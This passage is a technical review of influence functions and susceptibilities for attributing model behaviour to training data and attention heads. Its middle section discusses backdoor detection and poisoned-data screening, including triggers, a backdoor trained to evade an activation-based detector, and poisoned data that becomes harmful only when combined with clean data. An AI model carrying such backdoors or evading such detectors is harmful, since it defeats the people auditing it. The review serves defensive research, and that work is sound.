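Which method takes less compute depends on the number of test examples. EK-FAC must first fit its curvature factors, which takes work that grows as the cube of each layer's width, but it can reuse them for any number of test examples. The BIF needs no fitting, but at every draw it evaluates the loss on every training and test example under study. On ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia models in the comparison, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the BIF was about a hundred times faster. EK-FAC used a million text samples for fitting in the Pythia comparison, and its stored factors for the 2.8-billion-weight model took up 41 gibibytes.

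Those timings leave out the search for good sampler settings, which Kreer and colleagues acknowledge can take most of the total time. They also ran no retraining test on the largest Pythia models, where the BIF was faster. On the 2.8-billion-weight model, neither method's top-ranked sequences for a prompt about the assistant's objectives were easy to interpret. The BIF was more informative for single tokens, where it linked words with their translations and numerals with their spellings. It scores all such token pairs from the same draws, while scoring them all with EK-FAC would take too much computation.

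No other group appears to have repeated the retraining comparison. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses BIF correlations alongside classical influence scores at successive training checkpoints, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the BIF to detect anomalies.

Hessian-based rankings have also passed a harder test than removing random subsets. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used damped EK-FAC to find the sentences that taught small language models 15 grammatical phenomena, excluding sentences that contained the phenomenon. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained from scratch with the same initial weights and data order. For every phenomenon and in all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of matching length and word frequency.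 The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen for shared vocabulary had a smaller effect, so word overlap alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment supports using EK-FAC to select a group of influential sentences, but it didn't include the BIF or gradient similarity, either of which might have found an equally damaging set.

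## Influence scores as a screen for poisoned data and backdoors

An auditor can also use influence scores to decide whether to drop a training example or distrust an answer from a deployed model. For this, the auditor needs only the order of the scores and a threshold, not the accurate size of each score. But a useful screen must keep false alarms rare, and it should not pass data that are harmful only in combination.

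### Comparing an input with trusted examples

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses sampled influence to detect inputs that contain the trigger. The defender has the finished model and some trusted examples that the model handles normally, but no training data and no correct answers for new inputs.

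The method builds on the Bayesian influence function, which measures how two losses vary together as the weights move around their trained values. The defender splits the trusted examples into two sets. One supplies the gradients for SGLD, and the other serves as a reference. At each draw, the defender records the loss on every reference example and on the new input x, using the model's own answer to x in place of the correct one. The score is the average correlation between the two:

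score(x) = (1/m) Σ corr(ℓₓ, ℓⱼ), over the m reference examples j.

If the model processes x in the same way as the trusted examples, weight changes that raise the loss on those examples should also raise the loss on x, so a low score makes x suspect. The researchers use correlations because losses on triggered inputs tend to vary widely, and this variation would dominate a covariance. For images, they also try averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest class average, since a normal photograph of a ship needs to resemble only other ships. Another version also lowers the score when the two series of losses differ in mean or spread.

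The researchers explain the method with the same Laplace approximation that Kreer and colleagues used. A backdoor must leave performance on clean inputs intact, so it should lie mostly in directions where the clean loss is flat. Gradients on clean examples should lie mostly in steep directions, which would make the covariance between the two small. On a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the researchers found that 208 of its eigenvectors accounted for 90 per cent of the squared length of the clean gradients, compared with 1,605 for triggered inputs.

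This difference alone does not separate clean inputs from triggered ones well. If all gradients had the same sign along each eigenvector, the researchers' figures imply that correlations with trusted examples would be only about 7 per cent higher for clean inputs than for triggered ones. Most of the separation would have to come from the signs, which agreed with those of trusted gradients more often for clean inputs than for triggered ones.

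### Detection rates and false alarms

The main image test used ResNet-18 classifiers with 25 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the training data. The researchers measured success by the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = ½ (1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy),

where a rise in either quantity counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and blocking an attack that always works, without any loss of accuracy, scores 1.

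| Defence | Average DER |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| STRIP, the best existing defence tested | 0.833 |
| Average correlation | 0.890 |
| Highest class average | 0.910 |
| Class average, also penalising differences in mean and spread | 0.928 |
| Comparing all test inputs with one another as well | 0.972 |

The last method needs the whole batch of inputs in advance. The best method that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.63 when the attacker poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence.

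The researchers report no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. For each detector that judges inputs, they chose the threshold with the highest DER, which a defender could not do without knowing which inputs contained triggers. The DER counts a rejected clean input as an error, so it gives a rough estimate of false alarms. If the attack always worked beforehand and the classifier was otherwise accurate, a DER of 0.928 means the false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 14 per cent. Suppose each is 7 per cent, and 100 of a million inputs contain a trigger. The screen would then catch 93 and raise about 70,000 false alarms. The researchers suggest choosing a threshold that flags, say, 5 per cent of trusted examples, and first using a detector that needs less computation to reduce the number of inputs that need sampling.

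For language models, the reported metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. The existing detectors look for unusual activations.

| Model and backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Sampled influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, fixed phrase | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2-2B, trigger that depends on context | 0.761 | 0.982 |
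| Gemma 2-2B, trained to hide from an activation-based detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These near-perfect results come from an easy test. Every triggered prompt produced the same hostile sentence and no clean prompt did, so searching the answers for that sentence would also have scored 1.000. With at most 313 clean prompts, even a perfect result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. In the last row, the influence score still detected a backdoor that had been hidden from another kind of detector, but no one had trained a model to evade the influence score itself.

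A harder test used a model that judges sums as true or false on behalf of two characters, one of whom makes a systematic mistake. The trusted examples came only from the accurate character. The version of the score that compares all inputs with one another separated the two characters perfectly, even though both answer only "True" or "False". This is better evidence that the score depends on how the model reaches an answer, though the prompts still differ in the character's name.

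### The missing comparison with a linear score

None of the existing defences tested is an influence score. The researchers did not try a damped inverse Hessian or the cosine between two gradients, even though their explanation is a formula for a damped influence function.

The omission matters because the experiments used a ratio γ/t of 100 for the image models and 5,000 for the language models. If nearly all curvatures are below that ratio, the spring dominates and the correlation approaches the gradient cosine, which needs only one backward pass per input. The sampled score took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. A fair test would average the gradient cosine over the same reference examples. Without that test, the results support influence as a way to detect backdoors but do not establish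 that sampling improves detection.

A related experiment suggests that the gradient cosine might fail. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests whether attribution methods can trace a backdoored answer to the poisoned examples in a language model's fine-tuning data, using sets of 5,000 examples with 5 per cent poisoned. Gradient-based methods consistently did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. A method based on the model's internal representations had nearly 100 per cent precision. The task was to find training examples rather than flag inputs, so the result may not carry over. If the gradient cosine also failed on inputs, the sampler's success would probably depend on something the quadratic approximation leaves out.

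### Filtering the data and retraining

An auditor who has the training data can check whether a filter works by retraining the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from a narrow field makes it give harmful answers in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and an automated judge classed about 45 per cent of its answers to general questions as misaligned.

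They scored every training example by its estimated influence on misaligned answers, using both EK-FAC and the gradient cosine. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times for each filter, varying the initialisation and data order.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Highest 20% by EK-FAC influence | about 40% |
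| Lowest 20% by EK-FAC influence | almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20% according to a safety classifier | about 47% |

Removing the examples that the safety classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect, so the influence scores contained information missing from the classifier's ratings. EK-FAC was only slightly better than the gradient cosine, so correcting for curvature added little, as in the fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them. For two of the three datasets, scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, so an auditor cannot safely use a small model's scores to filter data for a larger one.

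Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied a similar filter to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe responses, using only the last four blocks of a model. They omitted the curvature correction, arguing that it was unnecessary because they needed only a ranking. Qwen, Llama and Olmo models retrained without the highest-scoring fifth of the examples were harder to jailbreak, and the success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22 per cent. The filter largely preserved the models' other abilities and worked better than asking a language model to judge the examples.

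Both filters reduced harm, but the remaining data was not harmless. Paulo and colleagues found that training on low-influence examples alone still produced a misaligned model. Training on one selection of 5 per cent of the bad advice led to about 20 per cent misaligned answers, and another selection of the same size led to as many as 60 per cent. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers note that their method cannot detect interactions between examples.

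### Harm that depends on the combination

A model with two parts shows how interactions affect the scores. Split the training data into parts A and B, and let x_A and x_B be their weights, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully included). Suppose the percentage of harmful answers is

effect = a·x_A + b·x_B + c·x_A·x_B.

The effect of both parts together is a + b + c, where c is the interaction. An influence score estimates a slope, which is a + c·x_B for A and b + c·x_A for B, so each score depends on what else the model has trained on. The table gives the sum of the two slopes before and after training on both parts.

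| Case | a | b | c | True joint effect | Sum of slopes, neither part included | Sum of slopes, both parts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful together | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
| Redundant | 40 | 40 | −35 | 45 | 80 | 10 |

The redundant case resembles the bad-advice experiment. After training on both parts, each has a slope of only 5, which correctly predicts that removing either one lowers the rate from 45 to 40. But either part alone would produce a rate of 40. A part's low score on the full dataset can therefore mean that the other examples would cause the same harm without it.

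The first case is more dangerous for an auditor who approves datasets separately. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning data with little effect on its own could create a backdoor once clean, contrasting data was added. In one experiment, adding the clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent, while answers to ordinary prompts hardly changed. They warn that auditing data in isolation can miss such effects, which they observed in two small language models and an image classifier but did not test in larger models or in pretraining.

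Clarke and colleagues did not test attribution scores, so applying their result to those scores is an inference. In the two-part model, an auditor who scores A without B gets a slope of 1 and might approve it. Scores from a model trained on both parts would be 11 for A and 10 for B. The auditor would see that something was wrong, but the clean part would look almost as harmful as the poisoned one, because removing either would remove most of the effect. These scores also depend on measuring the harmful behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger. On ordinary prompts the behaviour barely changes, so both scores could be close to zero even if the method worked perfectly.

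Replacing the Hessian with a sampler does not solve this problem. A sampled covariance is also a slope at the current data weights, and adding slopes leaves out c whenever they come from a model trained on neither part. The interaction is a second derivative. If Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes in the loss from giving each part more weight, differentiating −t Cov(φ, Δ_A) again gives

t² E[(φ − E[φ])(Δ_A − E[Δ_A])(Δ_B − E[Δ_B])].

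A sampler could estimate this from existing draws. But a dataset of 4,000 documents has about eight million pairs to check, and noise would make some of them look important by chance.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a pairwise term to the Hessian-based forecast. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ be the direction in which removing example i moves the weights, and let H_φ be the Hessian of φ. The forecast for removing a group S becomes

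change in φ ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇φᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) Σ uᵢᵀH_φuⱼ,

where the first sum runs over examples in S and the second over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. They tested it by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the new forecast always had a higher rank correlation with the results than the ordinary sum, by as much as 0.67.

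They also used the forecast to choose 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The average score on seven tasks was 57.3 when they chose examples by individual influence, 63.0 when they chose at random, and 66.9 when they included the pairwise term. The examples with the best individual scores were probably too similar to one another, as they were in the smaller image tests, where this method chose examples from only a few classes.

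The pairwise term might miss the effect that Clarke and colleagues found. It accounts for the curvature of φ but assumes that each example moves the weights independently of the others. Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on linear regression, in which clean data changes which input feature the fitted model associates with the behaviour. The output of a linear regression is linear in the weights, so if φ is that output, H_φ and the pairwise term are both zero. Training a model on the combined data would reveal the interaction, provided the auditor's test prompts contain the trigger.

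## Susceptibilities of components in small language models

Influence scores link a model's behaviour to its training examples, but an auditor may also want to know which part of the network is responsible. In a language model, the attention heads are natural candidates because each has its own weights. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss from disturbing one head responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular kind of text. This response is called a susceptibility, and they estimated it from posterior samples. At a minimum of the loss, the usual Hessian-based estimate of the susceptibility is zero for every head and every kind of text.

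### Varying one head at a time

Let q′ be the distribution of the narrower kind of text, such as legal opinions. As before, a shift towards q′ adds a multiple of Δ to the mean loss L, where Δ is the mean loss on q′ minus L.

To isolate a head C, Baker and colleagues split the weights w into the head's own weights v and all the others, u. With stars for trained values, their observable is

φ_C(w) = D(u − u*) × [L(w) − L(w*)].

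D is the Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike that is zero unless every weight outside the head has its trained value. The average of φ_C therefore reflects only how much the loss rises as the head's own weights vary.

For a token y that follows a context x, with loss ℓ, the per-token susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L).

Averaging χ over tokens from q′ should give the head's response to a shift towards q′. Baker and colleagues estimated the average and the response separately, using a 10 per cent mixture for the shift. Across heads and datasets, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.96, and the slope between them was 9.8, where the theory predicts 10.

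Because of the spike, each estimate combines two sets of samples:

χ̂ = −E_C[(L − L*)(ℓ − L)] + E_C[L − L*] × E[ℓ − L].

Here L* is the loss at the trained weights, E_C is an average over samples in which only the head's weights vary, and E is an average over samples in which all weights vary. The exact susceptibility also contains a positive factor for each head, which Baker and colleagues do not compute, so the sizes of the raw values are not comparable across heads. Elliott and Murfet point out that this factor is the same for every token, so dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes it.

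After subtracting each head's mean, Baker and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the head helps to predict the token (which they call expression) and a positive value to mean that it hinders that prediction (suppression). The values form a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head.

### What separated from what

The model was a small transformer with about three million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no other processing layers. It was trained to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. To estimate the per-token values, Baker and colleagues ran plain SGLD with t = 30, γ = 300 and a step size of 0.001, using four chains of 100 draws and minibatches of 16. They then took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and applied principal component analysis to each layer's matrix to find the patterns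 across heads that account for most of the variation between tokens.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Pattern across heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly matches heads that predict closing brackets |

If a rare pair of tokens appeared earlier in the text and its first token appears again, an induction head predicts the second. Earlier work on this model had found two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first layer that supply them with information. In the second component, these five heads had positive loadings and the other eleven had negative ones. The eight heads in each layer can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so an exact match in both layers is unlikely to be luck. Three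 more models, trained from different random starts, gave the same result.

The match is impressive given how little of the variance the second component explains. It was also stable when Baker and colleagues redrew the tokens ten times. The evidence for the third component is weaker. Five heads had positive loadings, and earlier ablation experiments had linked three of them to closing brackets.

Ablation sets a head's output to zero and measures the change in loss. For the two heads and two datasets that Baker and colleagues plotted, the per-token susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the effects of ablation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. But it also means that an auditor can't use a susceptibility to predict how removing a head would change the loss on a particular token. Susceptibilities also had no consistent relation to each head's direct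 effect on the scores of output tokens.

A second analysis, which used the susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 points in training, also separated the induction heads from most of the other heads in the second layer. It relied on the same kind of sampler, so it could have the same errors.

### Why the first-order estimate is zero

The per-token measurements took 16 GPUs about 50 hours for the four models, so an approximation that needs less compute would be useful. To leading order, a susceptibility equals an influence function divided by t, and computing the influence function requires the gradient of the observable. At a minimum of L, the gradient of the loss observable is zero, whichever weights we allow to vary, so the influence function is zero for every token, even with damping.

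Elliott and Murfet derive the next term for a regular minimum with a flat prior. Suppose that φ and ψ are zero at the minimum, and that φ also has zero gradient there. Then

Cov(φ, ψ) ≈ (1/2t²) [ tr(AΣBΣ) + (Σb)·(Φ:Σ) − (ΣAΣb)·(T:Σ) − (Σb)·(T:ΣAΣ) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- Σ is the inverse of the Hessian H.
- A and Φ are the second and third derivatives of the observable φ.
- b and B are the first and second derivatives of ψ, the change in the loss.
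- T is the array of third derivatives of L, which describe how its curvature changes from place to place.
- The colon sums a three-index array against a matrix, leaving a vector: the i-th entry of T:Σ is the sum of TᵢⱼₖΣⱼₖ over j and k.

The vector T:Σ is the gradient of the Hessian's log-determinant, so it points in the direction where the valley narrows fastest.

For the full loss, φ is L minus its minimum value. Then A = H and Φ = T, and since ΣHΣ = Σ, two of the four terms cancel. If a token's loss has gradient g and Hessian H_z, and the network has d weights, the result is

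Cov(L, ℓ − L) ≈ (1/2t²) [ tr(H_zΣ) − d − (Σg)·(T:Σ) ].

The first two terms in the brackets compare the token's curvature with the average curvature. Giving the token more weight moves the minimum in the direction −Σg, and the last term, which is cubic, depends on whether the valley narrows or widens in that direction.

An auditor might hope to save computation by drawing weights from the Laplace Gaussian and evaluating the real losses on those draws. This can give the wrong sign. Take L = x²/2 + x³/6, plus a quartic term that leaves a single minimum at zero, and a token with loss x. To leading order, the covariance between L and the token's loss, multiplied by t², is:

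| Method | t² × covariance |
|---|---|
| True posterior | −0.5 |
| Gaussian draws, quadratic approximation of L | 0 |
| Gaussian draws, real losses | +0.5 |

The Gaussian includes the cubic term's effect on the loss but omits its effect on the posterior, which is twice as large and has the opposite sign.

### Does structure prove a cubic term?

If L is exactly quadratic, T is zero and the cubic term disappears. The curvature terms remain, but they average to zero over the training data because the average of H_z is H. Elliott and Murfet conclude that these terms carry no structural information about which data points are linked to which directions. They therefore call the structured results of Baker and colleagues "direct evidence" that the cubic term is not zero.

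The conclusion holds for the average over all the training data, but not for individual tokens. Suppose two heads have one weight each and two kinds of token are equally common. Tokens of kind X have loss 0.9w₁² + 0.3w₂² and tokens of kind Y have loss 0.1w₁² + 0.7w₂². The mean loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²), which has no cubic term. With no spring, the exact values of t²χ are:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Full loss |
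|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Y | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The matrix separates both the tokens and the heads even though every loss is quadratic, so a structured response matrix doesn't prove that a cubic term exists.

Elliott and Murfet also argue that the learning coefficient of a regular model does not respond to the data at leading order. That coefficient is indeed d/2 for any data, but the susceptibility keeps L fixed as the observable while the posterior changes. If the observable changed with the data, its change would exactly cancel the response from the curvature terms.

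The restriction to one head provides another source of structure. In the estimator, the factor E[ℓ − L] comes from samples in which all weights vary, so it is the same for every head. For exactly quadratic losses without a spring,

t²χ = ½ [ λ_C (r − r_C) − r_C ],

where r is tr(H_zΣ) − d for the whole network, r_C is the same quantity for the head's weights alone, and λ_C is half the number of weights in the head. In a head with thousands of weights, λ_C is large and the shared value r can easily dominate. Every column of the matrix would then look much the same, as in the first principal component.

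On this account, the first component mainly shows which tokens' losses rise most when the whole network is disturbed. Baker and colleagues found positive values for word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets, and negative values for spaces and the starts of words. They interpret this as evidence that the model has learned to divide text into words. But the loss also has more room to rise on tokens the model can predict confidently, which could produce a similar pattern. Correlating the first component with E[ℓ − L] would test this.

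The shared term also makes it harder to interpret positive values as suppression. If a token's loss depends on the rest of the network but not on head C, r_C is at its lowest and χ can be positive even though the head has no effect on the token. The second component is less affected by this problem because it describes differences between heads.

### Weights away from a minimum, the spring and the sampler

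If training stopped short of a minimum, the mean loss still has a slope, so the first-order term returns and can easily outweigh the second-order terms. In a direction with curvature 1, under the settings of Baker and colleagues, the posterior's centre moves down the slope, but the spring holds it back so strongly that 91 per cent of the slope remains there. If the token's own slope is 1, a leftover mean slope of 0.002 contributes slightly more than doubling the token's curvature would. Some of the measured structure could therefore be ordinary first-order influence, which a Hessian-based method would detect if it used the actual gradient instead of setting it to zero.

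The spring also changes the cubic term. Elliott and Murfet's formula assumes a flat prior, but Baker and colleagues used γ/t = 10. In one dimension with curvature μ, including the spring replaces μ with μ + γ/t in the denominators and multiplies the cubic term by

(μ − γ/t)/(μ + γ/t).

This factor is negative whenever μ is below 10, and it is −0.82 when μ = 1. Even if the cubic term dominated the measurements, inferring its sign from them would require knowing the curvatures.

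Sampler bias can distort the pattern too. With exact gradients, a step size of 0.001 makes the variance 8 per cent too large in a flat direction and 82 per cent too large in a direction with curvature 50. The contributions from the curvature terms scale with the square of the variance, so they would be inflated by factors of 1.2 and 3.3. Small minibatches add noise. Every token's value comes from the same few hundred draws, so sampling errors are correlated between tokens and can look like structure. Random errors would not pick out the induction circuit in four separately trained models, but a systematic bias could affect all four in the same way.

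A transformer's loss is almost certainly not exactly quadratic, so it very likely has a cubic term. It is still unclear how much of the measured pattern that term produces.

### What the consistency theorem covers

Elliott and Murfet prove that the difference between the covariance for a finite dataset and the covariance for the whole data distribution tends to zero, even for singular models. The theorem also covers observables restricted to one component. It assumes independent data, losses that are analytic in the weights, and some limits on how often extreme values occur. Under a further condition, the estimator's average error also tends to zero.

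The theorem does not cover the errors of SGLD. It describes the limit as t grows and β falls to zero, which is far from the settings Baker and colleagues used, where t was only 30 and the spring was ten times as large as t. Tokens from the same document are also not independent.

At a regular minimum, the covariance for a loss observable shrinks as 1/t². Both the estimate and its target therefore tend to zero, and so does their difference, even if the estimate is always twice the target or has the wrong sign. To guarantee correct signs and rankings, a theorem would have to show that the difference shrinks faster than the target.

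### Physical data as an outside check

Nobody knows in advance which patterns a language model should learn or which data would help it most. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two simulated physical systems with known rules.

The first was percolation on a 16 × 16 grid. Each site is occupied with probability h, and the researchers keep only grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to predict the sites one by one, on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6. The distribution depends on h through a known formula, so its derivative is also known, and the susceptibility becomes

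χ(h) = −Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(K, ℓ)) / (h(1 − h)).

The inner covariance is between the number of occupied sites, K, and the model's loss, taken over grids. The outer covariance is taken over posterior samples of the weights. The observable φ is the loss on grids with the given h.

Most sites can be occupied or empty without affecting whether the path exists. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore separated out the critical sites, which must be occupied given what the model has already seen. The contribution from these sites was positive at every h and largest at small h. The researchers predicted that training on more grids with small h would help the model learn percolation. When they retrained it on data weighted towards small h, it was quicker to learn to generate connected paths, and it was slower when the data was weighted towards large h.

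The retraining is better evidence than a match with known heads because it tested a prediction. But the prediction was only a choice between two directions, so a guess would be right half the time. Three measures that take less compute (the loss, the size of its gradient, and the dot product with the gradient at critical sites) did not predict the result as cleanly, although the dot product showed some similar structure. The comparison did not include an inverse Hessian.

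The susceptibility for all sites is harder to interpret. It was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. Hitchcock and colleagues attribute this to the model fitting best near the middle. A one-weight model with loss ½(w − h)² and a spring pulling w toward 0.475 gives the opposite signs. At h = 0.55, the spring holds w below 0.55, so increasing h further pulls w closer to 0.55 and reduces the loss measured at h = 0.55. The reported signs would follow if the loss observable also changed with h, but it is fixed in the formula. Either higher-order terms dominate or the one-weight model omits something important.

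The second system was a box of colliding particles. It has no natural setting to vary, so Hitchcock and colleagues reweighted the data by exp(hψ), where ψ is the total force of the collisions. They then varied only the attention heads, which carry information between particles. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, meaning that more collisions would raise the loss. It turned negative just as the model's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the full loss stayed flat, so detecting the change required restricting to a component. The error on colliding particles already showed when the model learned to handle collisions, and the susceptibility added evidence that the attention heads were involved.

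Hitchcock and colleagues chose their sampler settings using diagnostics that did not depend on the susceptibilities, which reduces the risk of tuning them towards a desired result. They did not systematically test how much the results depend on those settings.

### The missing comparison

Neither Baker and colleagues nor Hitchcock and colleagues report a quadratic approximation alongside the sampled susceptibility. Elliott and Murfet's primer gives the formulas but doesn't test them on a language model. In the closest experiment, Ji and colleagues evaluated a quadratic approximation on the sampler's draws for Pythia-1B, but for learning coefficients, not susceptibilities.

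The same approach would work for the response matrix. For each draw, a researcher could evaluate every token's loss at the trained weights and a short distance either side of them in the direction of the draw. These three losses give the slope and curvature needed for the quadratic approximation. Recomputing the matrix from the approximated losses would show whether the second component still separates the induction circuit. If it did, the circuit would be detectable from slopes and curvatures along the sampled directions, without the higher-order terms in the measured losses. To remove those terms from the posterior as well, the researcher would have to repeat the calculation with draws from the matching Gaussian.

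## Re-weighting training data by a linear forecast

The percolation experiment tested only a choice between two directions. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses susceptibilities more ambitiously, to calculate which training data would produce a desired change in the model. Wang and Murfet measure rates of response on a trained model, use them to choose a new weight for each training example, and train a fresh model on the re-weighted data. The rates describe infinitesimal changes, but a weight may quadruple or fall to zero, so the method tests how well a linear forecast holds for large changes.

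### Inverting the response matrix

Suppose we track several measurements of a model's structure, such as the loss observable for each attention head, and can change the weight of many kinds of training data. The response matrix χ has a row for each measurement and a column for each kind of data. If h lists the changes in weight, the forecast change in the measurements is, up to a constant factor,

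Δμ = χh.

Patterning fixes Δμ and solves for h. There are usually far more kinds of data than measurements, so many choices of h give the same forecast. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the one with the smallest sum of squares, h = χ⁺Δμ.

The singular value decomposition splits χ into modes, each with a data pattern v, a structural pattern u and a singular value σ. Re-weighting the data along v changes the structure along u by σ times as much, so inverting χ means dividing by σ in each mode. No re-weighting can produce a structural change at right angles to every u.

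Dividing by a small σ amplifies measurement error. Suppose that two heads each respond at a rate of 1 to their own kind of text and 0.9 to the other's:

χ = (1, 0.9; 0.9, 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The singular values are 1.9, for a change that both heads share, and 0.1, for a change that separates them. We want to raise the first head's measurement by 0.1 and lower the second's by 0.1. The table shows what happens if a sampler misjudges the 0.9s.

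| Sampled value of the 0.9s | Chosen changes in weight | Actual changes in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +1, −1 | +0.1, −0.1 |
| 0.95 | +2, −2 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| 1.05 | −2, +2 | −0.2, +0.2 |

An error of 6 per cent in two entries doubles the effect, and an error of 17 per cent reverses it. If we had wanted to raise both measurements by 0.1, we would still have got an increase of 0.093 with the larger error.

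Ridge regularisation, a standard remedy, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r), which limits the effect of small modes, much as damping does for directions of low curvature. With r = 0.01, the weight changes in the last row shrink from 2 to 0.4, but their signs are still wrong. Elliott and Murfet note that the pseudo-inverse of a sampled matrix can be a poor estimate even when the matrix converges to the correct one. The ridge version with a fixed r does converge, but to a deliberately weakened inverse.

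### Growing and suppressing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet's first experiment avoids this sensitivity because its target is a single mode, so dividing by σ changes only the overall strength. They used the small language model of Baker and colleagues, whose second principal component links repeated text to the induction circuit. They scored every token in the new training data on that component, and tokens that continued a repeated sequence had strongly negative scores.

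Tokens with scores below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and the weight varied linearly for scores between −2 and 0. This departs from the formula, which would also have changed the weights of tokens with positive scores. Wang and Murfet trained four models from scratch in each condition, although they had measured the rates on a finished model.

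The linear forecast predicted the direction of the effect correctly in every condition. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated text more strongly. Models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while the unmodified models usually had one and sometimes two.

Wang and Murfet did not predict how large the response would be, but their measurements suggest that it was far from linear. The table gives the second component's share of the variance in susceptibilities for one model per condition. The last column gives the values expected from a straight line through the first two rows.

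| Weight on repeated text | Measured share | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| 1 | 2.96% | 2.96% |
| 2 | 2.88% | 4.94% |
| 4 | 2.16% | 8.90% |

This is only a rough check, because the share also depends on the other components and isn't the quantity the theory targets, but it fits the other measurements. Removing repeated text cut the heads' susceptibility to it about tenfold, while quadrupling its weight raised the final value only slightly. Extra examples of the same pattern seem to add little once the circuit has formed.

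A simpler explanation of the result is that a model can't learn to continue repeated text if it gets no training signal for doing so. A text search for repeated pairs of tokens could have supplied similar weights without sampling, but none of the four conditions used one. The susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

### Choosing between two bracket-matching algorithms

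In the second experiment, small transformers judged whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. On the excluded strings, a model that checks nesting scores close to 1, and a model that only counts scores close to 0.

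The posterior favours a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) when losses are equal, so Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise one algorithm's LLC more than the other's. They found two kinds and trained 100 models on data enriched with each.

| Training data | Forecast change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
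| More strings that are nested apart from two extra closing brackets | Rise for nesting | Rise for nesting, almost none for counting | 0.004 |
| More strings whose counts differ by two | Rise for counting | Fall for both, largest for nesting | 0.497 |

Both datasets shifted the models towards the intended algorithm. But in the last row the LLC of the counting solution fell when it should have risen, and the shift happened only because the LLC of the nesting solution fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for linear response to hold.

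Target mismatch could also explain the wrong sign. The susceptibility forecasts the average of the *original* loss under the new posterior, but the check used an LLC recomputed with the *new* loss. Suppose the new data raise the curvature in one direction from 1 to 1.1, with t = 100 and γ = 500 as in this experiment. The average of the original loss, multiplied by t, falls from 0.083 to 0.082, but the LLC estimate with the new loss rises to 0.090. These two quantities move in opposite directions however small the increase in curvature is. Averaging the original loss over samples from the new posterior would show which explanation is right.

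### Debiasing a reward model

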